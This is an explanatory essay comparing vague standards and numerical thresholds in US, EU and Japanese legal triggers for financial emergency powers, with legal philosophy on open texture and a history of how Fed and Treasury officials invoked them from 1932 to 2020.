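# Vague Standards and Numerical Thresholds in the Legal Triggers for Financial Emergencies

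## What a legal trigger is and why some are left vague

Financial emergency law consists largely of powers that officials may not use in normal times. For example, a central bank may lend to firms it could not normally lend to, or a deposit insurer may pay people who would normally bear a loss. Each power has a trigger, a condition that must be met before anyone may use it, and the law's drafters must choose how to word that condition.

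In US banking law, Congress has used both vague standards and numerical thresholds. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allows the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to make emergency loans in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, must normally resolve a failed bank at the lowest cost to its insurance fund. Under the systemic risk exception, it may depart from this least-cost rule when following it "would have serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability". Neither phrase contains a number, but the 1991 reform that created the least-cost rule also set a numerical threshold. Regulators class a bank as critically undercapitalized, usually the last stage before closure, once its tangible equity (roughly, what the owners would have left after paying every debt) is 2 percent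 or less of its total assets.

A supervisor can check the 2 percent threshold against a balance sheet but has no comparable way to check whether circumstances are exigent, so two honest officials with the same papers may disagree. The sponsors of the proposed US AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, which would allow shutdown orders against AI systems, faced the same choice between a numerical threshold and a vague standard.

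### Runs, insurance and the lender of last resort

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and puts most of the money into loans and bonds that pay back over years. The small part it keeps in cash is enough as long as few customers want their money on the same day. When many do, the bank has to sell assets quickly at poor prices. The losses reduce its capital, and a bank that could have repaid everyone over several years may be unable to do so within days. Customers who withdraw first get all their money, but later ones may not, so a depositor has good reason to withdraw as soon as she expects others to, even if she thinks the bank's loans are sound. The resulting bank run spreads to other banks when their depositors notice that their own bank resembles the failing one, and when forced sales push down the price of bonds that those banks also hold.

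Deposit insurance removes the reason to join a bank run, but only up to a limit. The FDIC covers $250,000, and a depositor with more than that shares in the bank's losses. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Bank Failures* (2026) explains the limit partly on the grounds that larger depositors are expected to be able to monitor how much risk their bank takes. With the limit in place, large depositors can still run. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which failed in March 2023, together had an estimated $231 billion of uninsured deposits in 2022, and officials feared that uninsured depositors at other banks would run too.

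A lender of last resort, usually the central bank, lends cash to a bank against the loans and bonds that the bank cannot sell quickly. The bank can then pay people who want their money back without selling its assets in a hurry at low prices. Such a loan helps a bank that is short of cash, but it does not repair one whose assets are worth less than its debts. During a run, officials often cannot tell which kind of bank they are dealing with, because the value of the assets depends partly on whether the run stops.

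Section 13(3) extends this sort of lending beyond banks. Congress added it in July 1932, after thousands of banks had failed, and required borrowers to post acceptable collateral and show that they could not get adequate credit elsewhere. Wheelock's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers* quotes Fed governor Charles Hamlin's letter asking Senator Carter Glass for this power. "I firmly believe, but cannot prove," Hamlin wrote, that many merchants with satisfactory collateral were unable to borrow. Like Hamlin, officials who declare a financial emergency often cannot prove what they believe.

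Officials also have very little time. Depositors can move money all day while a bank is open, so a run may grow while an official waits for better evidence. A weekend offers a pause, because most markets and bank counters are shut. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday, and by Sunday evening, before Asian markets opened and well before American banks did, the government had announced that all its depositors would have their money.

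### What a finding does

A legal trigger takes effect only when an official or body named in the law decides that its condition is met. This decision, called a finding or determination, changes people's legal position. Under the least-cost rule, for example, the FDIC may repay uninsured depositors only as far as the cheapest resolution of a failed bank allows. In March 2023, on the written recommendation of the boards of the FDIC and the Fed, the Treasury Secretary determined that the systemic risk exception applied to Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, and the FDIC guaranteed their uninsured deposits. The FDIC estimated the cost, which uninsured depositors would otherwise have borne, at $16.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. The finding changed the law governing claims on the banks' loans and bonds but did not add to the value of those assets.

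Even when the law leaves such a finding to an official, the finding may be wrong. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) made a similar point about courts in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, chapter 7 of *The Concept of Law*, using an analogy from sport. Once a game has an official scorer whose rulings are final, the players' opinions about the score no longer affect the result. But the scorer still has a duty to apply the scoring rule, and may break it by recording a run when the batsman never moved. Error would be impossible only in a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion", where the rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says it is.

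Emergency findings work in much the same way. A Treasury Secretary who invokes the systemic risk exception is like the scorer: the guarantee takes effect even if she has misjudged the danger, but critics can still say she was wrong because the statute contains a test she was supposed to apply. A vaguer test gives them less basis for that criticism, and a sufficiently empty one would reduce the trigger to scorer's discretion.

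### Open texture

A drafter might try to limit this latitude by listing the emergencies in advance. Friedrich Waismann's 1945 paper "Verifiability" gives a general reason to expect gaps in any such list, which he called open texture. As *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts 2019) restates the idea, a term has open texture if a case could arise in which neither the term's established use nor the facts settle whether it applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead, and a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Whether "cat" and "gold" still apply is unsettled, because people have defined the words only as far as they have needed to.

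Such cases also arise in real life. Shapiro and Roberts borrow Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother", which was clear while the woman who produced the ovum was always the woman who carried the child. Once medical technology allowed these to be two different women, the word's established meaning didn't settle which of them was the mother. The word "bank" has a somewhat similar history. The firms that took money repayable on demand were once mostly chartered banks. Then money market funds began to take such money without a bank charter, and in 2020 the Fed used Section 13(3) to support them.

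Hart brought the idea into law with the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether the rule covers bicycles, airplanes, roller skates, or a child's electric toy car. Hart traced the difficulty to two handicaps that all legislators share, ignorance of fact and indeterminacy of aim. The legislators who wrote the park rule did not foresee the toy car, so they never decided how much quiet they would give up for children's play, and someone has to make that choice when a child brings one to the park.

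The indeterminate aim is probably the bigger problem for emergency law. In 1991 Congress could perhaps have imagined a run on a mid-sized bank with rich depositors, but it had no occasion to decide how many billions it would spend to stop one. Similarly, the legislators of 1932 were thinking of merchants in towns without banks. According to Wheelock, the Fed made 123 loans under Section 13(3) in the following four years, totaling $1.5 million. In 2008 lending under the same provision peaked at $710 billion, and the Fed's loans protected the creditors of an investment bank, Bear Stearns, and an insurer, AIG. A list written in 1932 would almost certainly have left those firms out, and many in Congress later thought they should have been left out.

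Philosophers disagree about how far open texture extends. Ben-Yami, who traces Waismann's idea to Wittgenstein, objects that Waismann did not properly separate gaps in meaning from gaps in knowledge. The distinction matters for the theory of language but much less for an official, who has to decide in either case. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, raises a more practical objection. He denies that law must have an open texture beyond that of its wording. If he is right, a legislature can have a rigid trigger if it wants one, even for cases it did not foresee. Flexibility is then a choice that lawmakers have to defend. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, points out that Hart did defend it. Hart counted open texture as an advantage because it lets officials apply a rule sensibly to problems that its authors could not foresee.

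A vague trigger still has meaning, because general words clearly cover some cases and clearly exclude others. In 1958 Lon Fuller challenged Hart with the example of a military truck that patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial, and argued that nobody can tell whether the rule against vehicles covers it without asking what the rule is for. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, replies that the example has force only because a truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, no one would have thought the rule relevant. Similarly, the simultaneous collapse of the country's four largest banks would clearly have "serious adverse effects on financial stability", while the closure of one small rural bank in a calm year would not. Disputes arise over the wide range of cases in between.

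### Other ways for words to be unclear

Lawyers and journalists tend to call any unclear wording "vague", which hides differences that matter to a drafter, since the remedies differ.

A word is ambiguous when it has two separate meanings, as "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river. Context nearly always shows which meaning is intended, and a definition can remove the ambiguity permanently.

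Vagueness of degree is the lack of a sharp line along a scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* illustrates it with bald tires. A new tire is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber never makes a tire bald, so by repeating that step one can seem to prove that no tire ever goes bald. "Serious" in the systemic risk exception is vague in the same way, because no single extra dollar of damage turns a mild effect into a serious one. Lawmakers can remedy this kind of vagueness with a number, such as a minimum tread depth or a capital ratio. As Waismann put it, "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot."

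A statement can also be sharp but too general for its purpose. Soames (2010), in *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, recalls telling a benefits officer that his two children were both over 21. She found this too vague because some children stay eligible until their 26th birthday, so she needed their ages. The phrase "economic conditions" is similarly unspecific because it could refer to employment, credit or prices, over a week or a decade.

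Finally, legislatures may leave a term vague on purpose to delegate the judgment to someone else. Hart described legislatures that require an industry to charge a "fair rate" or provide "safe systems" of work and let an expert body specify what that means, because individual cases vary too much for a uniform rule. Ronald Dworkin even held that abstract terms of this kind are not vague, since they are meant to make the person applying them work out what the standard requires. The Congressional Research Service explains the systemic risk exception similarly, saying that policymakers have broad discretion because systemic risk is unpredictable and moves fast.

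The wording of the exception combines these features. "Serious" is vague in degree, "economic conditions" is unspecific, "financial stability" has open texture, and the whole clause delegates a judgment. A legislature could replace the delegation with a number, which would remove the vagueness of degree. Some open texture would remain, because the 2 percent threshold depends on what counts as equity and as an asset, and financial firms keep inventing contracts that accountants have not yet classified.

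### Rules, standards and the errors they produce

Legal theorists call a trigger like the 2 percent line a rule and one like "serious adverse effects" a standard. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. *How to Do Things with Standards* distinguishes the two by their vocabulary. A rule uses relatively precise, descriptive terms, while a standard uses evaluative or vague ones that require judgment from whoever applies them. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act and officials give a standard its content afterwards. The delay hurts depositors. Anyone can look up the $250,000 limit before opening an account, but in March 2023 a company with $10 million at Silicon Valley Bank could not know until Sunday evening whether the exception would cover it.

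Hart argued that a rule works well where one easily recognized feature outweighs almost everything that might accompany it. The law can forbid killing, with a short list of exceptions, because hardly any circumstance makes a killing acceptable. It cannot do the same for carelessness, because the sensible precaution changes with the situation. Hart added that some rules work because people need a rule and its exact content matters little, such as which side of the road to drive on. The deposit insurance limit is partly a rule of this kind. Financial emergencies look more like carelessness. Withdrawals that a banking system absorbs easily in one month can cause several banks to fail in another, depending on interest rates, what other banks hold and what depositors have just read.

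A rule that picks out the wrong feature, or the right one imperfectly, will cover some cases outside its purpose (over-inclusion) and miss some within it (under-inclusion). Fuller gives an example of over-inclusion in which a station forbids sleeping to keep people from living there. A tired passenger who nods off while waiting for a late train breaks the rule, even though he is not living in the station. The same rule is under-inclusive when a man camps on a bench for a week but sleeps elsewhere, because he has not broken it.

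An emergency law's trigger produces false alarms if it is over-inclusive and leads to missed crises if it is under-inclusive. For example, a bank's capital ratio can fall below the threshold even though the bank has already agreed to be rescued by a stronger one. The ratio can also be well above the threshold when a run begins, because it measures losses accountants have recorded, while depositors react to losses they expect.

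A standard allows officials to avoid both errors if they judge well. It is often impossible to establish afterwards whether they did, because no one can observe what would have happened had they made a different finding. The Congressional Research Service leaves open whether the 2023 guarantee was needed. The failure of two mid-sized banks posed little risk in isolation, and other banks might have withstood the withdrawals on their own, but the guarantee may also have prevented a wider run that would have brought some of them down.

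## What the main financial triggers say

The 2023 guarantee is hard to judge partly because the law required the Treasury Secretary to compare what would happen if the FDIC followed the least-cost rule with what would happen if it did not. Other emergency powers in finance require quite different findings. The Fed can lend under Section 13(3) without any such comparison. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the global financial crisis, lets the government put a failing financial company into FDIC receivership instead of bankruptcy, but only after the Secretary has made seven findings.

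Six questions bring out the differences between these clauses:

- What is under threat?
- How bad must the harm be?
- How likely must it be? (Drafters usually settle this by choosing between "would" and "could".)
- With what alternative must the official compare it?
- How urgent must the situation be?
- Must the official also find that the proposed action would help?

Where the wording leaves a question open, the official has to answer it.

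### The systemic risk exception

The least-cost rule in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* requires the FDIC to compare the possible ways of meeting its obligation to insured depositors at present value, using a realistic discount rate to convert future payments and recoveries into today's dollars. The FDIC must also record its assumptions, such as how much of the bank's assets it expects to recover, and keep the record for at least five years. A related provision forbids the FDIC to increase the deposit insurance fund's losses by protecting uninsured depositors or other creditors.

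When Congress wrote this rule in 1991, it included an exception that prescribes no calculation. The Treasury Secretary can lift both limits for a failed bank by determining that obeying them "would have serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability", and that action under the exception "would avoid or mitigate such adverse effects". The Secretary must therefore predict what would happen both with the limits and without them.

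Suppose a bank fails with $50 billion of uninsured deposits, and the cheapest resolution would pay those depositors 90 cents on the dollar, leaving them with a $5 billion loss. The Secretary has to estimate the effects of that loss, such as firms missing payroll or depositors running from other banks. She also has to leave out harm that would happen anyway. For example, if the failed bank was the main lender to local wineries, they would lose their lender even if the FDIC paid uninsured depositors in full. Then she has to estimate how the same firms and depositors would behave after a guarantee.

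The action must help, but this requirement is fairly easy to meet. "Mitigate" has no minimum, so a guarantee that slightly eased a severe panic would qualify, and the Secretary need not find that the benefit exceeds the cost. The FDIC may act only "as necessary to avoid or mitigate such effects", which limits the size of the response. A critic could accept that some guarantee was justified and still argue that covering every depositor went further than necessary.

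The word "would" is more demanding. Officials might see a one-in-ten chance that following the rule will set off a run costing the economy $1 trillion. The expected cost is $100 billion, about six times the FDIC's cost estimate for the 2023 guarantee, so a guarantee looks worthwhile. But they can't honestly say that following the rule would cause the run, because they think it probably wouldn't. They can instead rely on the phrase "financial stability". A banking system with a one-in-ten chance of a run is already less stable than one with no such chance, so they can treat the added risk itself as the adverse effect. This argument works less well for "economic conditions", which mostly worsen only if the run happens.

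An older power in the same section of the U.S. Code has a looser test of likelihood. The FDIC may assist a bank when "severe financial conditions exist which threaten the stability" of many insured banks, or of banks with large resources. The severe conditions must already exist, but they need only threaten further damage. The assistance must also be intended to reduce the FDIC's own risk, and the least-cost rule still applies.

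Since 2010 the exception has covered only banks in receivership. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress imposed this limit to rule out using the exception for broad programs like those of 2008.

### Title II

Title II applies to financial companies that would normally go through bankruptcy, such as securities firms or the parent companies of banks. Its trigger, in the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination*, also requires a finding of serious harm and a finding that action would help, but its wording differs from the exception's in three ways.

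The harm must be to "financial stability in the United States", with no mention of economic conditions. A collapse that put many people out of work without disturbing the financial system would not qualify. When they recommend action, the Fed and the FDIC must describe the likely effect on economic conditions in low-income, minority and underserved communities, but the Secretary need not make a finding about that effect.

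The Secretary considers the effects of the company's failure together with its resolution under ordinary law, so harm from the failure itself counts, including the kind the wineries suffered in the earlier example. Harm is therefore easier to establish than under the exception, where she may count only harm that results from obeying the least-cost rule.

Finally, in deciding whether action would help, she must consider its effectiveness, its cost to the Treasury and the chance that it would encourage creditors and shareholders to take excessive risks. She has no formula for weighing them.

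The Secretary must make five other findings. The first is that the company is "in default or in danger of default". A company meets this test if bankruptcy proceedings have begun or will likely begin promptly, if losses have used up or will likely use up nearly all its capital, if its assets are or will likely be worth less than its debts, or if it cannot or likely will not be able to pay its bills. The Secretary must also find that no viable private alternative could prevent the default, and that the effects on creditors, shareholders and others are appropriate given the benefit to financial stability. The last two findings are that a regulator has ordered the company to convert into shares any convertible debt covered by the order, and that the company meets the legal definition of a financial company. Officials can largely check these two from documents.

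Each additional finding gives critics another specific claim to dispute, and can also make an official less sure that the whole trigger is met. Suppose the Secretary is 90 percent confident in each of the five findings that call for real judgment. If the findings were independent, she would be only 59 percent confident that all five were true. In practice they tend to be true together. A company big enough to endanger the financial system is also one that few private buyers could afford, so her overall confidence would probably be higher.

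Under the exception the FDIC "may" act, but under Title II the Secretary "shall" start the process of appointing a receiver once she has made all seven findings. A Secretary who thinks receivership unwise therefore has to withhold at least one finding.

### Section 13(3)

The trigger in Section 13(3) is the phrase "in unusual and exigent circumstances". In such circumstances, the Board of Governors, which runs the Fed, may authorize emergency lending by a vote of at least five members. The phrase does not specify what must be under threat, or how bad or likely the harm must be.

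The circumstances must be both "unusual", which implies a comparison with normal times, and "exigent", which means calling for prompt action. A ten-year decline in farm lending might be unusual without calling for prompt action. A bank that needs cash by Friday has an exigent problem, though it may be an ordinary one. Section 13(3) is the only one of the three US clauses that makes urgency a separate condition. In the exception, urgency appears only in the heading, "Emergency determination by Secretary of the Treasury".

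The Board does not have to find that serious harm would follow if it did not lend, or that lending would reduce the harm, so neither half of the double counterfactual is required. The closest equivalent is a separate requirement that the borrower be unable to get adequate credit elsewhere. But that concerns only one borrower's options, and a weak firm could meet it even in a calm year.

The opening words permit the Board to act when certain circumstances exist, and contain no verb such as "determines". Officials nevertheless treat them as calling for a formal decision. Fettig (2008), in *The History of a Powerful Paragraph*, records that the Board made the findings required by Section 13(3) on Sunday, March 16, 2008, before the loan connected with the purchase of Bear Stearns.

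Of the three US triggers, this one comes closest to what Hart called scorer's discretion. Congress has restricted the power mostly through other conditions. Since 2010, the Fed has been able to use it only for programs with "broad-based eligibility" and only with the Treasury Secretary's prior approval.

### Where the words came from

The wording of Section 13(3) has a close predecessor in the first Glass-Steagall Act, which in February 1932 gave the Fed a temporary power to lend to its member banks "in exceptional and exigent circumstances". According to *The Political Origins of Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act* (Sastry, 2018), this was the first time "exigent circumstances" appeared in the Federal Reserve Act.

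That power, Section 10B, covered only banks with capital of $5 million or less that had run out of the assets the Fed normally accepted. Borrowers had to pay at least one percentage point more than the highest rate on the Fed's ordinary lending, and five Board members had to approve. The power was due to expire on March 3, 1933.

Hamlin wrote to Senator Glass less than five months after the act passed, enclosing a draft amendment that has not survived. Nobody can now tell whether Hamlin or Glass replaced "exceptional" with "unusual", or whether either meant anything by it. "Unusual" is arguably the weaker word, since many things are unusual without being exceptional, but there is little evidence that the difference mattered to anyone at the time.

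Congress moved quickly. Glass introduced the amendment on Monday, July 11, attached to a small road bill. That day President Hoover vetoed a relief bill that would have let a different agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, lend to any person. The Senate passed Glass's proposal on Tuesday, and both houses had approved the final version by Saturday. Most Board members learned of the plan only after Glass had introduced it, and they objected that the Board had had no proper chance to consider it.

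Lawmakers revised the amendment that week, disputing who could borrow, against what security and for how long. Senator Wagner limited the power to two years, and Glass later removed the limit. The conference committee, which reconciled the House and Senate bills, added partnerships to the list of borrowers and dropped a ban on using the new loans to back the currency. But the phrase "unusual and exigent circumstances" stayed the same in every version, and Sastry's account contains no definition of it or argument about its meaning.

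This silence has at least two explanations. In the depths of the Depression, members of Congress may have thought it was obvious what counted as an emergency. They may also have relied on the other restrictions, since the Fed could at first accept only short-term commercial paper of the kinds it already took from its member banks.

Later legislation partly supports the second explanation. In March 1933 Congress let the Fed lend to individuals, partnerships and corporations against US government securities. These loans were very safe, and Congress required neither an emergency nor five votes for them. In 1935 it made Section 10B permanent and removed the emergency condition, leaving the Fed able to lend to member banks on any collateral. Congress kept the condition in Section 13(3), where the borrowers were outside the Federal Reserve System and did not have to offer government securities.

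The first recorded application of the phrase came within days of the law's signing. The Reserve Banks had surveyed credit conditions, and Hoover read the results for one district as evidence that banks were refusing sound loans, thereby raising unemployment and holding back business. He told the Board that the kind of emergency described in the new law "has now arisen". The Board then authorized lending for six months from August 1. Its members argued about which loans the law allowed and decided that "corporations" did not include banks.

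Hoover was worried about credit for ordinary businesses, and Sastry concludes that the section's framers had the same purpose. In 1991, however, Senator Christopher Dodd described an amendment that relaxed the collateral rules as a way to respond when "the overall financial system threatens to collapse". Congress passed the amendment without changing the trigger. According to the amendment history in the U.S. Code, it also left the trigger unchanged in 1935 and 2010, when it changed the terms of lending and the eligible borrowers.

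The clause does not name what must be under threat, so Congress could expand the power without rewriting the trigger. Congress has also used the phrase outside lending. According to LegiList's summary, *Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins Act*, the Fed may take enforcement action "in unusual and exigent circumstances" against state-regulated issuers of stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value.

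### Votes, records and deadlines

Congress used numbers in all three US clauses, but mostly for procedure. Drafters can specify an exact number of votes or days even when they can't say how much financial damage is "serious".

These procedural conditions are part of the trigger whenever officials must meet them before using the power. If too few Board members vote for a Section 13(3) loan, the Fed can't make it, however bad the crisis. The voting requirement prevents one frightened official from using the power on a false alarm, but it can also prevent the Fed from responding to a real crisis.

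Small differences in the voting rules can determine whether a single governor can block action. Section 13(3) requires five votes from the Fed's seven-member Board. The systemic risk exception requires two-thirds of the members of the Fed's Board and two-thirds of the FDIC's. If two of the Fed's seats are empty, all five remaining governors must support a Section 13(3) loan, but four could recommend using the exception if empty seats do not count toward the two-thirds.

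Under the exception, both boards must make a written recommendation. The Treasury Secretary then makes the finding "in consultation with the President", whose agreement the clause does not expressly require. Any one of the three can therefore block the process. This is a real check, but perhaps a weaker one than three separate decisions suggest, because in a fast-moving run all three are likely to rely on much the same information and can easily make the same mistake.

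Title II uses a similar procedure, but the Securities and Exchange Commission replaces the FDIC in the vote for brokers, and the director of the Federal Insurance Office replaces it for insurers. The written recommendation under Title II must cover eight subjects, including whether a private rescue is likely and why bankruptcy would be inappropriate, while the exception has no such list. A Title II recommendation should therefore give a later reader more to check, provided the officials had time to address the subjects in substance.

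After a decision under either the exception or Title II, the Secretary must also document the finding and keep the record for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. She must notify congressional committees of a finding under the exception within three days and describe its basis. Under Title II, she must notify them within 24 hours of the receiver's appointment, and her notice must cover nine subjects as far as information is available. Within 60 days, the FDIC must report on the company's finances and the plan for winding it down. The Fed must send Congress its justification for a Section 13(3) loan within seven days.

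These later duties can't stop a mistaken guarantee, and the exception doesn't cancel a guarantee if a notice arrives late. The duties can still affect the decision, since an official who knows that an auditor will read her reasons has an incentive to write better ones. The FDIC must also recover any loss under the exception through a special levy on the banking industry.

### What changed in 2026

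In July 2026 Congress added to the reporting duties under the exception, through a law mainly about housing. GovInfo's list of provisions affected by the *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026) includes the section of the Code that contains the exception, but not Section 13(3) or the Title II trigger. Section 905 of the act, as printed in the *Congressional Record*, replaces the clause on the GAO's review and adds a paragraph on reports by the failed bank's regulator. It does not change the clause that contains the trigger, so the Secretary must still make the same two findings, after the same votes, as in 2023.

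The earlier law required a GAO review but set no deadline. The GAO must now report within 60 days of the finding and again 180 days after that. It published its review of the 2023 finding by the end of April that year, which would have met the 60-day deadline. The bank's regulator must report within 90 days and again 210 days later. It must disclose its examination reports from the previous three years, along with any failures in its own supervision. The regulator can take 60 more days if it is still working to stabilize the banking system.

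Most of the new review requirements concern why the bank failed. The GAO already had to examine the basis for the finding, the purpose of the action and its likely effect on risk-taking. Section 905 adds mismanagement, executive pay, supervisory shortcomings, the actions of regulators and the role of outsiders such as auditors and credit rating agencies. These reports may help prevent the next failure, but they will help less in deciding whether the Secretary was right, because a badly run and badly supervised bank can fail without its uninsured depositors' losses endangering anyone else. None of the new requirements specifically directs the GAO to examine whether the guarantee reduced the harm, although it could do so when reviewing the basis for the finding.

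### Two foreign clauses

Like the FDIC's exception, the European Union's lifts a restriction on the use of public money. EU law generally forbids governments to support firms in ways that distort competition, but Article 107(3)(b) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the European Commission approve aid "to remedy a serious disturbance in the economy of a Member State". The government proposing the aid must notify the Commission and normally wait for its approval.

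The clause requires much the same severity as the US exception, but its timing is different. A government can remedy only something that has already gone wrong, so on a literal reading the clause covers a disturbance that has begun, not one that officials merely expect. The aid must have a particular purpose, but the clause doesn't require an explicit finding that the aid will work. Because the clause concerns harm to a whole national economy, it is an awkward fit for trouble confined to one region.

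Japan's clause is more forward-looking. Under Article 102 of the Deposit Insurance Act, the Prime Minister may approve a capital injection for a bank, financial help beyond the usual cost limit, or nationalization. Each measure requires a risk of extremely serious disruption to the credit system, nationally or in the region where the bank operates, if the measure is not taken. The Council for Financial Crises, a group of senior ministers and officials, must deliberate first. To nationalize a bank, the Prime Minister must also find that the financial help would not prevent the disruption.

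The Japanese clause requires worse harm than the US exception but accepts a lower likelihood of it, which suits a danger that is improbable but would be disastrous. The officials who saw a one-in-ten chance of a trillion-dollar run could make the Japanese finding without treating the risk itself as the harm. They would instead face a dispute over how small a chance still counts as a risk, and Article 102 sets no number for that.

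The table sets the five clauses side by side.

| | Section 13(3) | Systemic risk exception | Title II | EU, Article 107(3)(b) | Japan, Article 102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is under threat** | Not stated | Economic conditions or financial stability | US financial stability | A member state's economy | The national or a regional credit system |
| **How bad** | Not stated, beyond "unusual" | "Serious adverse effects" | "Serious adverse effects" | "Serious disturbance" | Extremely serious disruption |
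| **How likely** | Not stated | "Would" | "Would" for the harm; "likely" is enough for the default | Already present, on a literal reading | A risk is enough |
| **Compared with what** | Nothing; a separate rule concerns the borrower's other credit | Following the least-cost rule | Failure and ordinary resolution | Not stated | Not taking the measure |
| **How urgent** | "Exigent" | Not stated, but the bank must be in receivership | Default or danger of default | Not stated | Not stated |
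| **Must the action help?** | No | Yes, "avoid or mitigate" | Yes, taking cost and risk-taking into account | Its purpose must be "to remedy" | Implied |
| **Who decides** | Five Fed governors, with Treasury approval | Treasury Secretary, on the votes of two boards and after consulting the President | Treasury Secretary, by a similar route | European Commission | Prime Minister, after the Council deliberates |
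| **First notice to Congress** | 7 days | 3 days | 24 hours | Not applicable | Not applicable |

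## How officials have applied the words

Officials have had to decide many times since 1932 whether circumstances were "exigent" or effects "serious". Their decisions show what the words require better than the statutes do. The evidence for these decisions has ranged from a passing clause in the Fed's minutes to an eight-page staff memorandum. In several cases hardly anyone doubted that there was an emergency, and the outcome depended on another condition, such as whether the borrower had enough security.

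### Section 13(3) before 2008

In the summer of 1932 the Board opened emergency lending across the whole country at once, so it was probably the other conditions, on security and the availability of credit elsewhere, that limited the 12 Reserve Banks to 123 loans in four years.

In 1934 Congress added Section 13(b), which let the Reserve Banks supply working capital to established businesses for up to five years, even without an emergency. By the end of 1935, according to Fettig, they had approved 1,993 loans totaling about $124.5 million, some 80 times the Section 13(3) total. Section 13(b) had easier terms as well as no emergency condition, so either difference could explain the increase. The easier terms are the more likely explanation, because the Board had already found that there was an emergency.

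The Fed then made no loans under Section 13(3) until 2008. In 1966 and 1969, when high interest rates were drawing deposits out of savings institutions, the Board authorized emergency lending to them, but none borrowed. The Congressional Research Service (2008) wrote that nobody had invoked the clause in more than 70 years, which is true of loans but not of authorizations.

The Fed also declined to lend in some fairly clear emergencies. In 1970 the Nixon administration sought help for the failing Penn Central Railroad. The request stalled in Congress, and the Fed instead offered to support banks whose customers were affected by the railroad's debts. In 1975 Fed officials advised against lending to New York City. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a policy group called the Financial Markets Center argued that emergency loans to airlines should be an option, but the Fed made none. Circumstances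 that week were unusual and exigent on any reading, so the wording of the standard can't explain why the airlines got no loans. The Board "may" lend when the trigger is met, and it does not have to explain a decision not to lend.

### Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns, an investment bank, paid for its holdings largely by borrowing against them for short periods. In March 2008 its lenders stopped renewing the loans. According to a Fed statement reported by Crane Data, they no longer trusted that they could sell the collateral for enough to get their money back.

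On Friday, March 14, the Board authorized credit to Bear Stearns through JPMorgan Chase. On Sunday it approved a loan of up to $30 billion to help JPMorgan buy the firm. The Federal Reserve (2008) minutes for that Sunday give the legal basis in one phrase, "given the unusual and exigent circumstances". They describe the security for the loan at greater length. A pool of Bear Stearns assets had to cover the loan in full. Under the announced terms, the Fed lent $29 billion against $30 billion of assets, and JPMorgan agreed to bear the first $1 billion of any loss.

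In *Testimony of William Poole*, Poole (2012) gave Congress a lawyer's memorandum complaining that the Board "merely asserted" that the circumstances existed. The complaint is fair as applied to the loan, but the Board gave slightly more explanation for the facility it created that weekend to lend to other large securities dealers. Swanson, in *Fed Minutes Says Bear Stearns Actions, Primary Lending Facility Necessary*, reports that the Board cited "recent, rapidly changing developments" that had impaired many of the markets where dealers borrow, and evidence that dealers "might have difficulty" finding money elsewhere. These reasons include no figures, and "might" is much weaker than the "would" in the systemic risk exception.

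The weekend also showed that even the five-vote requirement in Section 13(3) can depend on a judgment about urgency. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2008), which reported on the minutes, the Board could not assemble five governors in time and relied on an emergency provision. Congress had added such a provision in 2002, in a law about terrorism insurance. It allows fewer than five members to use Section 13(3) when the matter is too urgent to wait for the rest.

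### Lehman, AIG and a continuing emergency

Six months later, the Fed treated two large firms differently within two days. Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on Monday, September 15, without a Fed loan. On Tuesday the Board authorized a loan of up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. If circumstances were unusual and exigent on Tuesday, they surely were on Monday too, so that phrase does not explain the difference.

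Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, later said that Lehman could not meet the security condition because it lacked enough good collateral for a loan that would have saved it. AIG, he said, could pledge valuable insurance businesses. The economist Laurence Ball disputes this in a book, arguing that Lehman's collateral was sufficient. If so, officials chose to let the firm fail when the law did not force them to. Under either account, the decision did not depend on the meaning of "unusual and exigent."

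By this time the Board had begun to treat the emergency as ongoing. When it widened the collateral that dealers could offer, it relied on circumstances that "have continued since" March, according to Federal Reserve minutes. It had also considered keeping the dealer facilities open past year-end if those circumstances persisted. Senators reviewing the Bear Stearns rescue had concentrated on a period of 96 hours in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 110-974*.

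An emergency can last for months, because dealers who might lose their funding on any given morning need a lender available every morning. But a continuing finding of emergency is also convenient for the Board, which can change the collateral it accepts or the borrowers it lends to without arguing again that an emergency exists.

The Board used the power most broadly that autumn. On October 3, staff presented options for the market in commercial paper, the short-term IOUs that large companies sell to cover wages and other bills (Federal Reserve, 2008, minutes). Four days later the Fed announced a program to buy such paper, and its holdings reached $350 billion in January 2009.

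### The 2020 and 2023 programs

The Congressional Research Service notes that the restrictions Congress added in 2010 did not prevent the Fed from responding aggressively to the COVID-19 pandemic. Few people questioned whether the pandemic was "unusual and exigent." In March 2020, the Board began setting up programs to support commercial paper, money market funds and corporate bonds. It later added programs to support loans to cities and midsize companies.

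Treasury consent mattered more. In November 2020 Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin declined to extend several of the programs beyond the end of the year. The Fed said publicly that it would have preferred to keep them because the economy was still strained, but it had to close them even though nobody had found that the emergency was over.

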